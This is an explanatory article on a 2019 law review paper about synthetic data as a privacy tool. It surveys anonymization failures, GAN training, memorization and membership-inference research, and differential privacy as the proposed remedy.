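# "Privacy and Synthetic Datasets" (2019) by Steven Bellovin, Preetam Dutta and Nathan Reitinger

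## The article and the data-sharing problem it addresses

*Privacy and Synthetic Datasets* (2019) is a 52-page article by Steven Bellovin, Preetam Dutta and Nathan Reitinger in volume 22 of the *Stanford Technology Law Review*. They ask whether an organization can protect the people in its files by releasing synthetic data in place of the real records. Synthetic data consists of artificial records, generated by a model fitted to real records, that keep the real records' statistical patterns. Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger call it "a valid, privacy-conscious alternative to raw data, but not a cure-all". They recommend combining it with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. They also find that American privacy statutes forbid some safe sharing and permit some unsafe sharing.

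Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger came from both computer science and law. In 2019 Bellovin was a professor of computer science at Columbia University with an affiliate post in its law school, and he spent the 2018–2019 academic year on sabbatical at Fordham's law school. His research, according to Columbia University's *Steven M. Bellovin—Biography*, covers security, privacy and related public policy, and he had earlier been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. Dutta earned a doctorate in computer science at Columbia, working on the security of machine learning. Reitinger holds a law degree from Michigan State University and a master's from Columbia, and a profile by FinRegLab, a research organization, describes his doctoral work at the University of Maryland as combining law and computer science.

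Few legal scholars had written about synthetic data when the article appeared, and few did for some years afterwards. Lee (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI*, still called it "surprisingly underexplored" in legal scholarship. He cites the article among works that treat synthetic data mainly as a way to protect privacy.

### Why holders of records want to share them

Each row in these datasets describes one person, such as a patient's admissions, a subscriber's film ratings, or a user's search queries. Summary tables are usually safer to publish, but readers can use them to answer only the questions the compilers thought of. An outsider who has the rows themselves can test a new hypothesis or rerun a published analysis to check it. Achilleas Ghinis, a data scientist writing in the statistics magazine *Significance*, gives both reasons for sharing the rows and adds that research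 the public has paid for should be open to the public.

Pooling data also makes samples larger, as the computer scientist Raymond Ng points out in University Affairs' *The promise and pitfalls of synthetic data*. That matters a good deal for rare diseases, since any one hospital may have only a handful of cases. Companies have their own reasons to share data. Netflix published its subscribers' ratings so that outsiders would build a better recommendation system, and offered the winner a million dollars.

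The usual alternative to release is controlled access, which is cumbersome. Researchers in a Statistics Canada Research Data Centre have to leave their laptops and phones at the door. The Software Sustainability Institute, a British body that supports research software, says access to patient-level data is often slow and expensive. It also warns that withholding data can shelter bad research practice, including fraud.

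### Anonymization and three failures

The traditional way to release such records is to anonymize them first by removing or coarsening identifying details. This is done mainly through suppression, which deletes a value or masks part of it, and generalization, which replaces a precise value with a broader one. The example below applies both to the hospital record of an invented patient.

| Field | Original record | Released record | Operation |
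|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ana Ruiz | (blank) | Suppression |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1961 | 1960–1969 | Generalization |
| Sex | Female | Female | None |
| Home | ZIP code 48104 | Michigan | Generalization |
| Admitted | 3 July 2018 | 2018 | Generalization |
| Diagnosis | Heat stroke | Heat stroke | None |

This row has lost utility, meaning that it is less able to support the analyses that the real records would support. A researcher cannot use it to find out whether heat stroke admissions rise on the hottest days or cluster in certain neighborhoods.

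The released row still describes Ruiz. Whether a stranger can discover this depends on how many other rows look the same and what else the stranger knows. In a stricter form of the technique, called k-anonymity, the data holder keeps coarsening the identifying fields until every row matches at least k − 1 others in those fields. With k = 10, a search for Ruiz returns at least ten rows. But if everyone in that group came in with heat stroke, the searcher still learns her diagnosis.

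A data holder who coarsens a dataset still cannot control what outsiders know, and that knowledge defeated the privacy protection in three well-known releases. In *Synthetic Data*, a later encyclopedia entry, Reitinger cites all three as background to the present debate.

Massachusetts had given researchers the hospital records of state employees without names but with birth date, sex and ZIP code. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, compared these records with the voter roll of Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Weld was the only voter on the roll with his combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code, so she could identify his hospital records.

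In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each username. Because people type their own surnames, towns and illnesses into search engines, reporters at *The New York Times* were able to identify one user, a woman in Georgia, from her queries. She confirmed that the searches were hers.

Netflix likewise removed the names from the ratings it published for its contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas at Austin, re-identified subscribers by comparing the file with public ratings on the film site IMDb. They calculated that eight ratings and their approximate dates were enough to single out 99 percent of the subscribers in the file, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Lawsuits followed, and Netflix dropped its plans for another contest.

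Anonymization has also failed when experts designed it. In *Saying it's Anonymous Doesn't Make It So*, Sweeney, von Loewenfeldt and Perry later tested four protocols that privacy experts had drawn up for releasing law school records, and they put names to records under every one. Such failures are hard to prevent because nobody can list in advance which details will identify a person. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) raises the possibility that any single variable could identify someone in the right context, in which case no data could be released.

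### Subtractive and additive methods

Bellovin and colleagues call anonymization "subtractive" because the data holder removes information from the real records. Every gain in privacy reduces what an analyst can learn from them.

Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger put differential privacy in the same class for utility, although they rate its protection as close to perfect. Differential privacy typically adds random noise to results, which makes them less precise. A count of 12 patients might come out as 9 or 16, and a pattern based on a dozen people can disappear.

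Synthetic data, by contrast, is "additive" in their terms. The holder leaves the real records where they are and generates new ones, which the article describes as "almost-but-not-quite replica data". An artificial heat stroke patient can have a full birth date, a full ZIP code and an exact day of admission, since none of them belongs to Ana Ruiz. The researcher can again use dates and neighborhoods, to the extent that the model has captured how heat stroke varies with them. Reitinger compares this to a jigsaw puzzle with every piece replaced. The new pieces fit together as the old ones did, but they make a different picture.

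Other writers define anonymization more broadly. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off*, for example, includes synthetic data and differential privacy, while the article's argument depends on distinguishing both from anonymization.

### What synthetic data is and how a model makes it

*What is Synthetic Data?*, an explainer on a website about differential privacy, defines a synthetic dataset as a stand-in for an original dataset that has the same format and reflects the same statistical properties, but contains only fake records. This definition excludes much of what is also called synthetic data, such as the simulated cities where developers of self-driving cars train their software. Those simulations raise few of the privacy questions that a table of patient records does.

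Synthetic data is older than modern machine learning. According to LMU Open Science Center's *Synthetic data*, the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little proposed it independently in 1993. Both suggested replacing values in a dataset with values drawn from a statistical model. In this older kind of synthetic data, a person decides which properties of the original the copy must preserve.

Ghinis demonstrates a simple version using about 7,500 voters from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. He records the share of respondents in each state, then the share of each race within each state, then the share of each gender within each combination of state and race, and so on through the variables. To make an artificial voter, he draws a state at random using the recorded shares, then a race using the shares for that state, and continues until the row is full. He made 10,000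 synthetic copies of the survey. On average, support for Donald Trump in five swing states was between 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points lower in the copies than in the survey. Individual copies differed more from the survey, especially for small groups such as Hispanic voters.

With the newer kind, nobody writes down which patterns matter. The developer trains a neural network on the real table, and the network picks up the patterns by adjusting its own internal numbers. The article devotes particular attention to one design, the generative adversarial network or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. One of them, the generator, produces artificial rows, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. For a table of hospital records the process runs roughly as follows:

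1. The developer turns the table into numbers. Ages stay as they are, apart from rescaling, and a category such as diagnosis becomes a string of zeros with a single one.
2. The generator converts a list of random numbers into a row of the same format. Its first rows are nonsense, such as a newborn with a forty-year smoking history.
3. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated rows and returns, for each, a probability that the row is real.
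4. The training program compares these probabilities with the truth and adjusts the discriminator so that it makes fewer mistakes. It then adjusts the generator in whatever direction would have earned the generated rows a higher score.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many thousands of times. Impossible combinations score badly, so they become rare, and ordinary ones start to appear about as often as they do in the real table.
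6. The developer sets the discriminator aside, feeds the generator fresh random numbers and translates its output back into a table, with as many rows as anyone wants.

In symbols, write x for a real row, z for a list of random numbers, G(z) for the row that the generator makes from it, and D for the discriminator's probability that a row is real. Training then centers on one quantity:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

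Here E stands for the average over many rows. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real rows a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated rows a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it. In the ideal end state, D equals one half for every row, so the discriminator does no better than a coin toss. In a passage that Lee quotes, Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police, with the two competing until nobody can tell the counterfeit notes from the genuine ones.

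After training, the holder can publish a single artificial table and keep the model private. Many current products also give customers access to the model. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes services that let customers use the model interactively to generate unlimited datasets or request more rows of a particular kind.

### The argument in five premises

Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger's case for synthetic data, and for its limits, comes down to five premises.

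1. Anonymization protects people poorly and also costs utility. Holders who rely on it give up detail and may still expose the people in the file.

2. Synthetic data keeps more utility, because a model generates complete rows instead of deleting parts of real ones.

3. Synthetic data can still leak personal information. This applies above all to the plain kind, made without any formal protection, which Reitinger calls "vanilla". A model may retain particular training records and reproduce them in its output. The premise runs against a common intuition. Ghinis, for example, writes that his artificial voters are random by construction and so contain nothing that leads back to a specific individual. If that held for synthetic data in general, the data would need no further safeguard and legislators could simply exempt it from privacy law.

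4. Differential privacy limits the leak. Bellovin and colleagues therefore recommend building it into the production of synthetic data, and expect "a best-of-both-worlds scenario" in which the generated rows supply the utility and the mathematical limit supplies the protection.

5. Privacy statutes do not track this risk. Bellovin and colleagues find the statutes both over- and under-inclusive. Some give the chance of a leak too much weight and shut out data that could safely circulate, while others give it too little and let revealing data through. Better generators would not cure either fault, so the authors conclude that technical progress has to come with sound policy if useful data is to reach the people who could use it.

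## Whether plain synthetic data leaks personal information

Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger argue that plain synthetic data can still leak personal information. A GAN's training does not penalize copying, and a generator that returned the training rows unchanged would score perfectly. In practice, a generator usually does better by learning patterns that many rows share. If hundreds of patients in their fifties had heat stroke in July, the model can learn that pattern without depending on any one of them. But a patient with a rare disease and a $3 million bill may be the only example of her pattern, so whatever the model learns about such patients comes from her.

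Suppose a hospital that admitted Ana Ruiz trains a model on its admissions records and publishes the synthetic records the model generates. The most obvious harm is reproduction, where her record, or an identifiable part of it, appears among the synthetic ones. A stranger might also infer membership, which means learning that her record was in the training data. If the hospital treats only addiction, this would reveal that she was treated for it. Finally, someone who already knows her age, sex and neighborhood might use the synthetic records to infer an attribute, such as her diagnosis.

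A hospital that checks its synthetic table for copies of real rows guards only against reproducing those rows. Many early studies of synthetic data relied on checks like this, which measure how similar the artificial records are to the real ones.

### Canaries and exposure

Shortly before the article appeared, *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) measured memorization in text models that predict the next character or word. The researchers planted made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data. A canary might contain a random number, which does nothing to help a model predict the rest of the text. If the trained model gives that number an unusually high probability, the model has memorized it.

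In one demonstration, Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger added a single sentence with a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small neural network on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first three digits, the network supplied the other six.

To measure memorization by degrees, Carlini and colleagues defined a quantity called exposure. The tester lists every secret that could have filled the same blank, ranks them by the probability the model gives each, and looks up the rank of the true one:

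exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, the second term is log₂ 1, or zero, and exposure is at its maximum of about 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000, exposure is about 19.9 bits. A number absent from the training data would typically land halfway down the list, where exposure is 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

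Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in the financial news used to train a model, then ranked all billion candidates by the probability the model assigned them. The planted number came first, with about fifteen times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. An attacker would not have to try every candidate, because a search that follows the most likely digits first found a planted number of this length in about 100,000 queries.

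Memorization began well before the model had been trained too long, so overtraining does not explain these results. On a tenth of the news text, exposure reached 3 bits after one pass through the data and 8 bits after three. In a run on an even smaller sample, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the model was best at predicting text it had not seen. Standard techniques against overtraining did not prevent memorization. The researchers could still extract the canary after shrinking the network's internal numbers to a quarter of their original size. The network was then too small to hold even a compressed copy of the training data, so it was not simply storing the text.

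They found the same problem with secrets that nobody had planted. They recovered two credit card numbers and a social security number, out of ten such numbers they tested, from models trained on the emails of individual employees at Enron, the bankrupt energy company.

How much a model leaks depends heavily on the amount of training data. In the model behind Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, a canary that occurred once among a billion word sequences left no measurable trace, and one that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits. A hospital table of a few thousand rows, which a network goes through many times in training, is probably closer to the small experiments.

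Researchers still use canaries. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same exposure formula to fine-tuned models because it can detect a slight rise in a secret's likelihood even when the model never outputs the secret.

But this is indirect evidence about synthetic tables. The attackers in *The Secret Sharer* could query the model and see the probabilities it assigned, whereas someone who downloads a synthetic table sees only its rows. A model might memorize a record without any published row revealing it. Measuring the leak from a published table required a different experiment.

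### The linkage game

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, ran that experiment and took a phrase from the article as the claim to test. If synthetic data is a "valid, privacy-conscious alternative to raw data", they reasoned, it should protect every person in the file almost completely, whatever method an attacker uses. They set up a game between an attacker and a data holder:

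1. The attacker picks a target, whose full record the attacker already knows.
2. The holder draws 999 other people's records at random from a larger population.
3. The holder tosses a coin. On heads, the target's record becomes the thousandth in the file. On tails, a random other person's record does.
4. The holder trains a generative model on the file and uses it to make 1,000 artificial records.
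5. The holder tosses the coin again to decide whether to hand over the real records or the artificial ones, and tells the attacker which they are.
6. The attacker guesses whether the target was in the file.

The attacker's advantage is the probability of guessing "in" when the target is in, minus the probability of guessing "in" when the target is out. An attacker who guesses "in" 60 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second has an advantage of 0.4. Anyone holding the real records only has to look, so the advantage there is 1. Privacy gain, or PG, is the advantage that the holder takes away by releasing the synthetic records S in place of the real records R:

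PG = Adv(R) − Adv(S) = 1 − Adv(S)

A gain of 1 means the attacker learns nothing from the synthetic table about whether the target was in the file, while a gain of 0 means the synthetic table protects the target no better than publishing the real records would.

An attacker cannot simply look up the target in a synthetic table, so they must first train a classifier to detect whether the target's record was in the original data. Stadler and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the holder trains the model and has 10,000 records from the same population. The attacker assembles files from these records, trains models on them with and without the target's record, and generates synthetic tables from every model. The classifier learns to tell the two groups of tables apart using summary statistics such as averages, the frequencies of values in each column, or correlations between columns.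 For instance, a patient with a $3 million bill raises the average bill in a file of 1,000 by about $3,000, and a model that preserves the average carries that increase into the synthetic table.

They played the game on two datasets. Adult contains records of 45,222 people from the 1994 US Census database, and Texas contains 50,000 patient records from the state's hospitals in 2013. They chose ten targets from each, five at random and five because they were outliers with rare or extreme values, such as patients with very high charges or an unusually high risk of death.

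Three models without formal privacy protection generated the tables. The simplest, IndHist, reproduces the distribution of each column separately, without the links between columns. BayNet captures some of those links with a Bayesian network, which breaks the joint distribution into conditional probabilities. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN) adapted to tables.

The random targets were almost perfectly safe, but many of the outliers were not. The last column below expresses privacy gain as the share of guesses the attacker gets right, where 50 percent is no better than chance.

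| Targets and model | Privacy gain | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets, all three models | About 1 | About 50% |
| Four of five Texas outliers, all three models | Below 0.8 on average | Over 60% |
| Three of five Texas outliers, CTGAN | Below 0.3 | Over 85% |
| The same three outliers, IndHist | At most 0.77 | At least 61% |
| One Texas outlier, CTGAN | Below 0.005 | Over 99% |

CTGAN's synthetic table revealed as much about the patient in the last row as the real table did. Earlier studies had found that attackers without access to a model's internals did little better than chance. Stadler and colleagues argue that these studies missed people like this patient because they measured risk across the whole population.

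A data holder also cannot tell in advance who will be exposed. When an attacker used summary statistics to attack IndHist's synthetic Adult tables, the lowest gain for any target was 0.64. When the attacker used correlations, the lowest gain fell below 0.32 and a different person became the most vulnerable. IndHist samples each column independently and does not model correlations, but strong correlations in the real data can still survive in its output.

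Stadler and colleagues ran a similar game for attribute inference, in which the attacker knew everything in the target's record except one field. This game is harder to score fairly because, if most people admitted on hot days have heat stroke, the attacker can guess Ruiz's diagnosis from the table even when her record was never in the file. They therefore measured the attacker's success with the target's record in the file and subtracted the success with it left out.

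BayNet's tables gave all five Texas outliers nearly perfect protection for length of stay. The privacy gain for race was low, but this did not necessarily mean a serious leak. For the outlier the researchers examined more closely, even the real records had given the attacker little advantage, so the synthetic table could not reduce it much.

### Whether the criticism is fair

Stadler and colleagues tested the phrase about an "alternative to raw data", but Bellovin and colleagues ended that sentence with "but not a cure-all" and recommended adding differential privacy. Calling synthetic data an alternative to raw data is also a weaker claim than saying it gives every record near-perfect protection against every attack. Evidence that plain synthetic data exposes some outliers supports the article's warning. Stadler and colleagues nevertheless list the article among works that portray synthetic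 data as a silver bullet, which is hard to reconcile with "not a cure-all".

Stadler and colleagues have a better case against two other passages they quote. In one, Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger call synthetic data "the next, best step in sanitized data release". In the other, they say it keeps the nuances of the original data "without endangering important pieces of personal information". The Texas results contradict that second claim for plain synthetic data, though it could still be true of synthetic data with differential privacy. Stadler and colleagues also tested synthetic data with differential privacy, along with traditional anonymization.

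The game favors the attacker in some ways. Few real attackers have the target's complete record and 10,000 similar ones, and one person has more influence on a file of 1,000 than on a file of a million. The researchers also picked the outliers by hand, so their results don't measure what share of patients is at risk. On the other hand, their attacker saw only one synthetic table and could not query the model. A hospital also owes confidentiality to all its patients, including the one with the extraordinary bill, so a high average level of privacy is a weak defense.

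Reitinger, who co-wrote the article, has since accepted the finding by Stadler and colleagues. In his encyclopedia entry on synthetic data, he repeats their phrases "highly variable privacy gain" and "unpredictable utility loss". He still sees advantages over redaction, but describes synthetic data as far from a "silver bullet" for anonymity.

*In Defense of Synthetic Data* (2019), by the computer scientists Rodriguez and Howe, also cited the article, which was then unpublished, for the point that synthetic data opens a wider range of datasets to researchers. They observe that machine learning papers keep testing algorithms on public data about wine quality or plant species because data on subjects such as homelessness and education is often too sensitive to publish. A synthetic version of the sensitive data could serve as a benchmark even if it lost detail about individuals, and other researchers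 could use it to reproduce published results.

Rodriguez and Howe rely on synthetic data with differential privacy to protect privacy, so their defense is compatible with what Stadler and colleagues found about plain synthetic data.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended these tests to images and text. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) examines image classifiers trained on other images in place of the private ones. The attacker sees only the finished classifier, which is one step further removed from the real data than a published synthetic dataset.

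Like Stadler and colleagues, they focused on the most vulnerable records, which they represented with deliberately mislabeled pictures. They measured the share of private pictures that an attack could identify while wrongly naming only one in a thousand pictures from outside the training data. Blind guessing would identify 0.1 percent of the private pictures.

Several of the methods they tested condense a large collection into a small set of synthetic images. The developer starts with real pictures or something else, such as random noise, and then adjusts them. With one such method, the attack identified 18 percent of the vulnerable pictures when the synthetic images started as private photographs. When the images started as random noise, the attack identified only 0.24 percent, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 84 to 73 percent.

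With some methods, the membership inference attack rarely worked even though the synthetic images looked almost the same as the private ones. Zhao and Zhang do not count this as meaningful protection. A data holder who checks only for membership inference, or only for copies, can therefore miss a leak that the other check would find.

Attackers can also exploit access to the generator. Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) describe a membership attack that requires neither real data nor the model's internals. The attacker requests many synthetic samples and uses the structure they share with the training records. Because customers often have such access, *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* calls for judging the anonymity of the model, not just that of one dataset.

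A leak in synthetic text can be hard to tell from a coincidence. A model that has learned the format of American phone numbers will sometimes generate a real person's number by chance. To account for this, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, split the real records at random into two halves and generate synthetic text from only one of them. They search the output for details that occur in a single real record. Matches with the unused half, which they call phantoms, show how many matches to expect without a leak.

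In one set of tests, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, rewrote real records one at a time, with instructions to leave out personal details and avoid repeating exact sentences. On a dataset called Postings, 121 pieces of personal data still matched. Of these, 116 came from the half that the model had rewritten, and the other 5 were phantoms.

Amin and colleagues also tried to infer membership by measuring how close in meaning each unusual record was to the nearest synthetic one. They scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the attack reached 0.93 for reader comments from *The New York Times* and 0.86 for tweets. A search for copied phrases would miss many of these leaks. For example, one rewritten comment about drug money in Colombian soccer used mostly new words but named the same clubs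 as the original.

Rewriting is an easy case for the attacker because each synthetic text starts from one real text. Bellovin and colleagues were concerned with models that learn from a whole dataset and then generate new records. Amin and colleagues also tested this approach. They fine-tuned a small language model on three datasets containing fictitious personal details and sampled 100,000 texts from each resulting model.

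On the finance dataset they found 763 matches with personal data, of which 492 were with the half used for training and 271 with the half that wasn't. Since the halves were about equal in size, about 271 of the training matches probably occurred by chance too, which leaves roughly 220 that reflect actual leakage. Their membership attacks were also much weaker here, with a highest AUC of 0.63 across the three datasets.

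## Differential privacy as the proposed remedy

Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger expect a "best-of-both-worlds scenario" from adding differential privacy, but the noise that would stop leaks like these also reduces utility. The combination is still attractive because the data holder has to add noise only during training and can then generate as many rows as anyone wants.

### What the definition guarantees

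Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that makes a release, so nobody can check for it by looking at the released table. Suppose a hospital has two possible files, D and D′, that are identical except that only D contains Ana Ruiz's record. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a generator on the file and sampling a table. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every pair of files that differ in one person and every set S of possible outputs,

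Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The condition must also hold with the two files swapped, so Ruiz's record cannot raise or lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε.

An observer can use the table to update a guess about whether Ruiz was a patient. By Bayes' rule, the table multiplies the odds by at most e^ε. Someone who starts at 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1, which can rise to at most e^ε to 1, or a confidence of e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

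| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These ceilings apply even to an attacker who has every other record in the file. GovTech's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis*, a Singapore government guide, contrasts this guarantee with testing data by simulating attacks, which depends on assumptions about what attackers will do. But differential privacy does not hide general patterns, so a stranger could still guess Ruiz's diagnosis from the link between hot days and heat stroke.

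Most practical systems use a slightly weaker version, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mainly by Google researchers, suggests setting δ below 1/n, where n is the number of people, for example at 1/n^1.1. For 50,000 patients, that is about one in 148,000.

### Training a generator with clipping and noise

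To hide one person, a data holder limits how much that person can change the result, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. One patient changes a count by 1, so a little noise is enough. But a patient with a $3 million bill changes the hospital's total billings by $3 million, and noise large enough to hide that could obscure the total. If the hospital instead counts every bill above $100,000 as $100,000, it needs only a thirtieth of the noise, although the total will be too low.

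The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy, DP-SGD, applies both operations at every step:

1. The training program picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of adjustments to the network's internal numbers that would improve the network's performance on that record.
3. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed limit C until its length is C.
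4. It adds up these clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size.
5. It adjusts the network accordingly.
6. It repeats these steps, keeping a running total of the privacy cost, and stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

In symbols, with B records in the batch, gᵢ for the gradient of record i and σ for the noise level, the adjustment is

(1/B) × [Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise], where the noise has standard deviation σC

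Suppose C and σ are both 1. If the patient with the $3 million bill has a gradient of length 50, clipping cuts it to 1, about the size of the noise. The clipped gradients of two hundred patients who share a pattern can add up to a length of as much as 200, which the noise barely affects.

In a GAN, only the discriminator is trained on real rows, so the program needs to clip and add noise only when training the discriminator. The generator is trained using the discriminator's output, and any calculation on a differentially private result keeps the guarantee as long as it does not go back to the real data. This property, called post-processing, follows from the definition. The random numbers used for sampling do not depend on Ruiz's record, so her record can affect the synthetic tables only by changing which trained model is produced. For any set of synthetic tables, there is a set of trained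 models that would produce them, and the definition limits how much her record can change the probability of getting one of those models.

This helps the hospital a great deal. If it answered researchers' questions one at a time with noise, the privacy losses would add up. By the simplest accounting, a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each would total ε = 10. A generator trained at ε = 1 can produce a million rows, and researchers can run any number of queries on them while the total stays at ε = 1. However, differential privacy does not guarantee that the answers will be accurate.

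### Two programs that broke the guarantee

Stadler and colleagues tested two models with differential privacy using their linkage game, in which an attacker guesses whether a target was in the file. PrivBay is a version of BayNet that adds randomness when it chooses which columns to link and when it estimates the probabilities. PATEGAN is a GAN whose discriminator learns from the noisy votes of several models, each trained on a separate part of the data.

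They set ε to 0.1. According to a published bound, the attacker's advantage should then be at most e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105, and the privacy gain should be at least 0.89. At that limit, the attacker would guess right about 55 percent of the time, which is slightly looser than the 52.5 percent limit in the table above. Yet two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1, so the attacker guessed right more than 95 percent of the time for those two.

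The fault was in the programs. Both models require the range of each numerical column and the possible values of each categorical one in advance. To save users the trouble of supplying these, the programmers had the software read them from the real data, in a step that differential privacy did not cover. A patient's $3 million bill would widen the range of charges, and synthetic bills in the millions would then reveal that the patient was in the file.

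Stadler and colleagues fixed both programs by supplying this information separately. For the Texas data, they took the categories from the public description of the data and the ranges from another year's patients. Most outliers then had at least the minimum protection expected in theory, but a few still had less, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They also doubt that many data holders could do the same, since those with a small, unique dataset rarely have a similar one to draw on.

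### Comparison with anonymization

Stadler and colleagues then compared the repaired PrivBay with a traditional anonymization procedure that NHS England had described. The procedure groups categories, makes dates and places less precise, deletes rows with rare values, caps extreme numbers and enforces k-anonymity, here with k = 10.

Anonymization protected two of the five Texas outliers well, because it was likely to delete their rows. The other three had gains of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. BayNet raised the minimum for those three to 0.48, and PrivBay raised it to 0.77 at ε = 10 and 0.97 at ε = 1. At a gain of 0.77, the attacker guessed right a little over 60 percent of the time, although the guarantee at ε = 10 would allow near certainty. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible attack on the worst possible file, and this attack was much weaker. But one outlier lost some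 protection, as its gain fell from 1 under anonymization to 0.91 under PrivBay at ε = 10.

PrivBay's tables were less useful, though. Stadler and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of five risk-of-death categories a patient belonged to, and tested them on the following year's patients. With 1,000 training records, accuracy was 72.2 percent for real data, 70.5 percent for anonymized data, 68.0 percent for BayNet and 62.0 percent for PrivBay at ε = 10. With 5,000 records, it was 74.2 percent for real data, 68.9 percent for BayNet and 68.4 percent for PrivBay. The noise needed to hide one person does not grow with the number of records, so it distorts a larger dataset less.

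The synthetic data gave badly wrong averages. The mean accommodation charge was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the real samples but between $218,000 and $232,000 in BayNet's tables, and PrivBay's error at ε = 10 was $621,000. BayNet adds no noise for privacy, so noise cannot be the main explanation. Much of the error came from the substitute ranges. When the researchers let the models read the exact ranges from the file again, the error fell to $9,000 for BayNet and $34,000 for PrivBay, but three of the five outliers then had gains of 0.35 or less, whatever the value of ε.

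The researchers also measured how much one unusual patient's record helps a classifier make predictions about similar patients. In one case, including the record raised the chance of a correct prediction by 19 percentage points. Anonymized data preserved that benefit, while PrivBay at ε = 1 reduced it to 2 points. Better software could not fully restore the benefit, because differential privacy limits the influence of any single record. This is a serious drawback for fraud detection and rare-disease research, where unusual records matter most.

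Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offers no better tradeoff between privacy and utility than anonymization. Their evidence supports this for outliers but is weaker for general patterns, because they tested the utility of differential privacy with one program, on files of at most 5,000 records, using settings that let each column depend directly on only one other.

### Why preserving every correlation is hard

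In 2011 Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved a limit on generating differentially private synthetic data that applies even to flawless software. As Ullman explains in *What is Synthetic Data?*, any algorithm that produces such data and preserves the correlation between every pair of columns must, in the worst case, have a running time that grows exponentially with the number of columns.

The difficulty is specific to synthetic data. A table with 100 yes-or-no columns has only 4,950 pairs of columns, so a computer can quickly add noise to the counts for each pair. The hard part is finding, among 2^100 (about 10^30) possible rows, a set that fits all the noisy counts at once. *Faster Private Release of Marginals on Small Databases* (2013) presents a quicker private algorithm that returns a list of answers instead of rows, and suggests that this restriction may be unavoidable.

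Ullman and Vadhan's proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. Each person's row in the original data contains a signed message, encoded so that correlations between columns show whether the signatures are valid. A synthetic table that preserves those correlations must contain a valid signature. Since the algorithm cannot forge one, it must have copied a real person's, which violates differential privacy. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had used signatures in an earlier proof, but only for specially constructed questions. According to *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026), Ullman and Vadhan extended the result to natural questions, such as correlations between pairs of columns. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

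Hospital records do not look like a file of encoded signatures, and slightly weaker requirements make the problem manageable. *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain* (2021) gives an efficient method that preserves most but not all of the correlations, provided the number of people grows somewhat faster than the number of columns divided by ε. *Private sampling* (2021) reports that the problem is also tractable for typical data. *Efficient Algorithms for Privately Releasing Marginals via Convex Relaxations* (2013) makes it tractable by allowing synthetic rows that do not fit the original table's format.

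Practical programs usually fit a model with relatively few links between columns, which is often good enough for real data. They would still have to choose what to preserve even with faster computers. Ullman points out that an attacker could reconstruct nearly all the private data from a synthetic table that answered every possible counting question reasonably accurately.

### Methods and settings in 2025 and 2026

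For tables, Ponomareva and colleagues give particular attention to AIM, a program McKenna and colleagues introduced in 2022. The data holder lists the statistics researchers are likely to need. In each round, AIM looks for the combination of columns that its current model gets most wrong, allowing for the noise that measuring it would add. It then measures that combination with noise, refits the model and repeats until it uses up the privacy budget.

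GANs, which the article emphasized, have done poorly with differential privacy. Tao and colleagues (2021) found that GANs could not accurately preserve even the distribution of a single column. Fine-tuned language models are more promising because their pretraining already captures, for instance, that young teenagers rarely have graduate degrees. AIM still beats them on ordinary tables, although DP-TBART, a smaller model similar in design to these language models, outperformed AIM on data with complicated interactions among many columns.

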